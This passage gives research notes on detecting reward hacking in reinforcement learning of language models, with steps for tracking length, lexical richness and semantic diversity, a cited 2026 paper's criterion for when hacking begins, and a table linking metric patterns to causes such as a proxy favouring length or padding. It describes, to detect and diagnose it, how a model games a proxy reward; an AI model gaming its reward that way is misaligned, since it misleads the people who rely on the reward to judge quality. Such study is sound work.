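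3. Record average length, pooled HD-D and the average embedding distance among acceptable answers.
4. Plot all five measures against the training step. KL divergence is worth adding as a record of how far the model has moved, but not as a measure of harm.
5. Decide in advance what will count as the start of reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires two signs together: a wide enough gap between the proxy and a clean reward, and a known shortcut in enough of the high-scoring answers. It finds the first step that meets both conditions under 12 pairs of thresholds and takes the most common result.

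The table lists what each combination would suggest. Several causes can produce the same curves, so the last column gives a test that could distinguish between those causes.

| Proxy reward | Independent quality | Length | Pooled richness | Semantic diversity | Likely explanation | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Level | Level or down | Down | Narrowing without overoptimization | Count the distinct ideas among acceptable answers to see whether good ones disappeared |
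| Up | Up | Level or up | Up | Down | The same few ideas in more varied words | Label the main idea of each answer and compute the effective number of ideas |
| Up | Down | Any | Down | Down | Answers converge on a feature that the proxy overrates | Rewrite answers without the feature and score both versions with both measures |
| Up | Down | Up | Up | Level or up | Varied padding or off-topic text | Cut the extra text, then measure quality and diversity again |
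| Up | Level | Up | Any | Level | The proxy favours length | Score short and long versions of the same answers |
| Up on training prompts, level on new ones | Level | Level | Any | Down | Overtraining | Compare an earlier checkpoint on one attempt and on many |
| Up sharply | Level | Level | Level | Level | A few answers with extreme proxy scores | Read the 20 answers with the highest scores |
| Level | Level | Level | Any | Down | Drift among answers with equal rewards | Repeat the run with new random seeds and see whether it settles on different answers |
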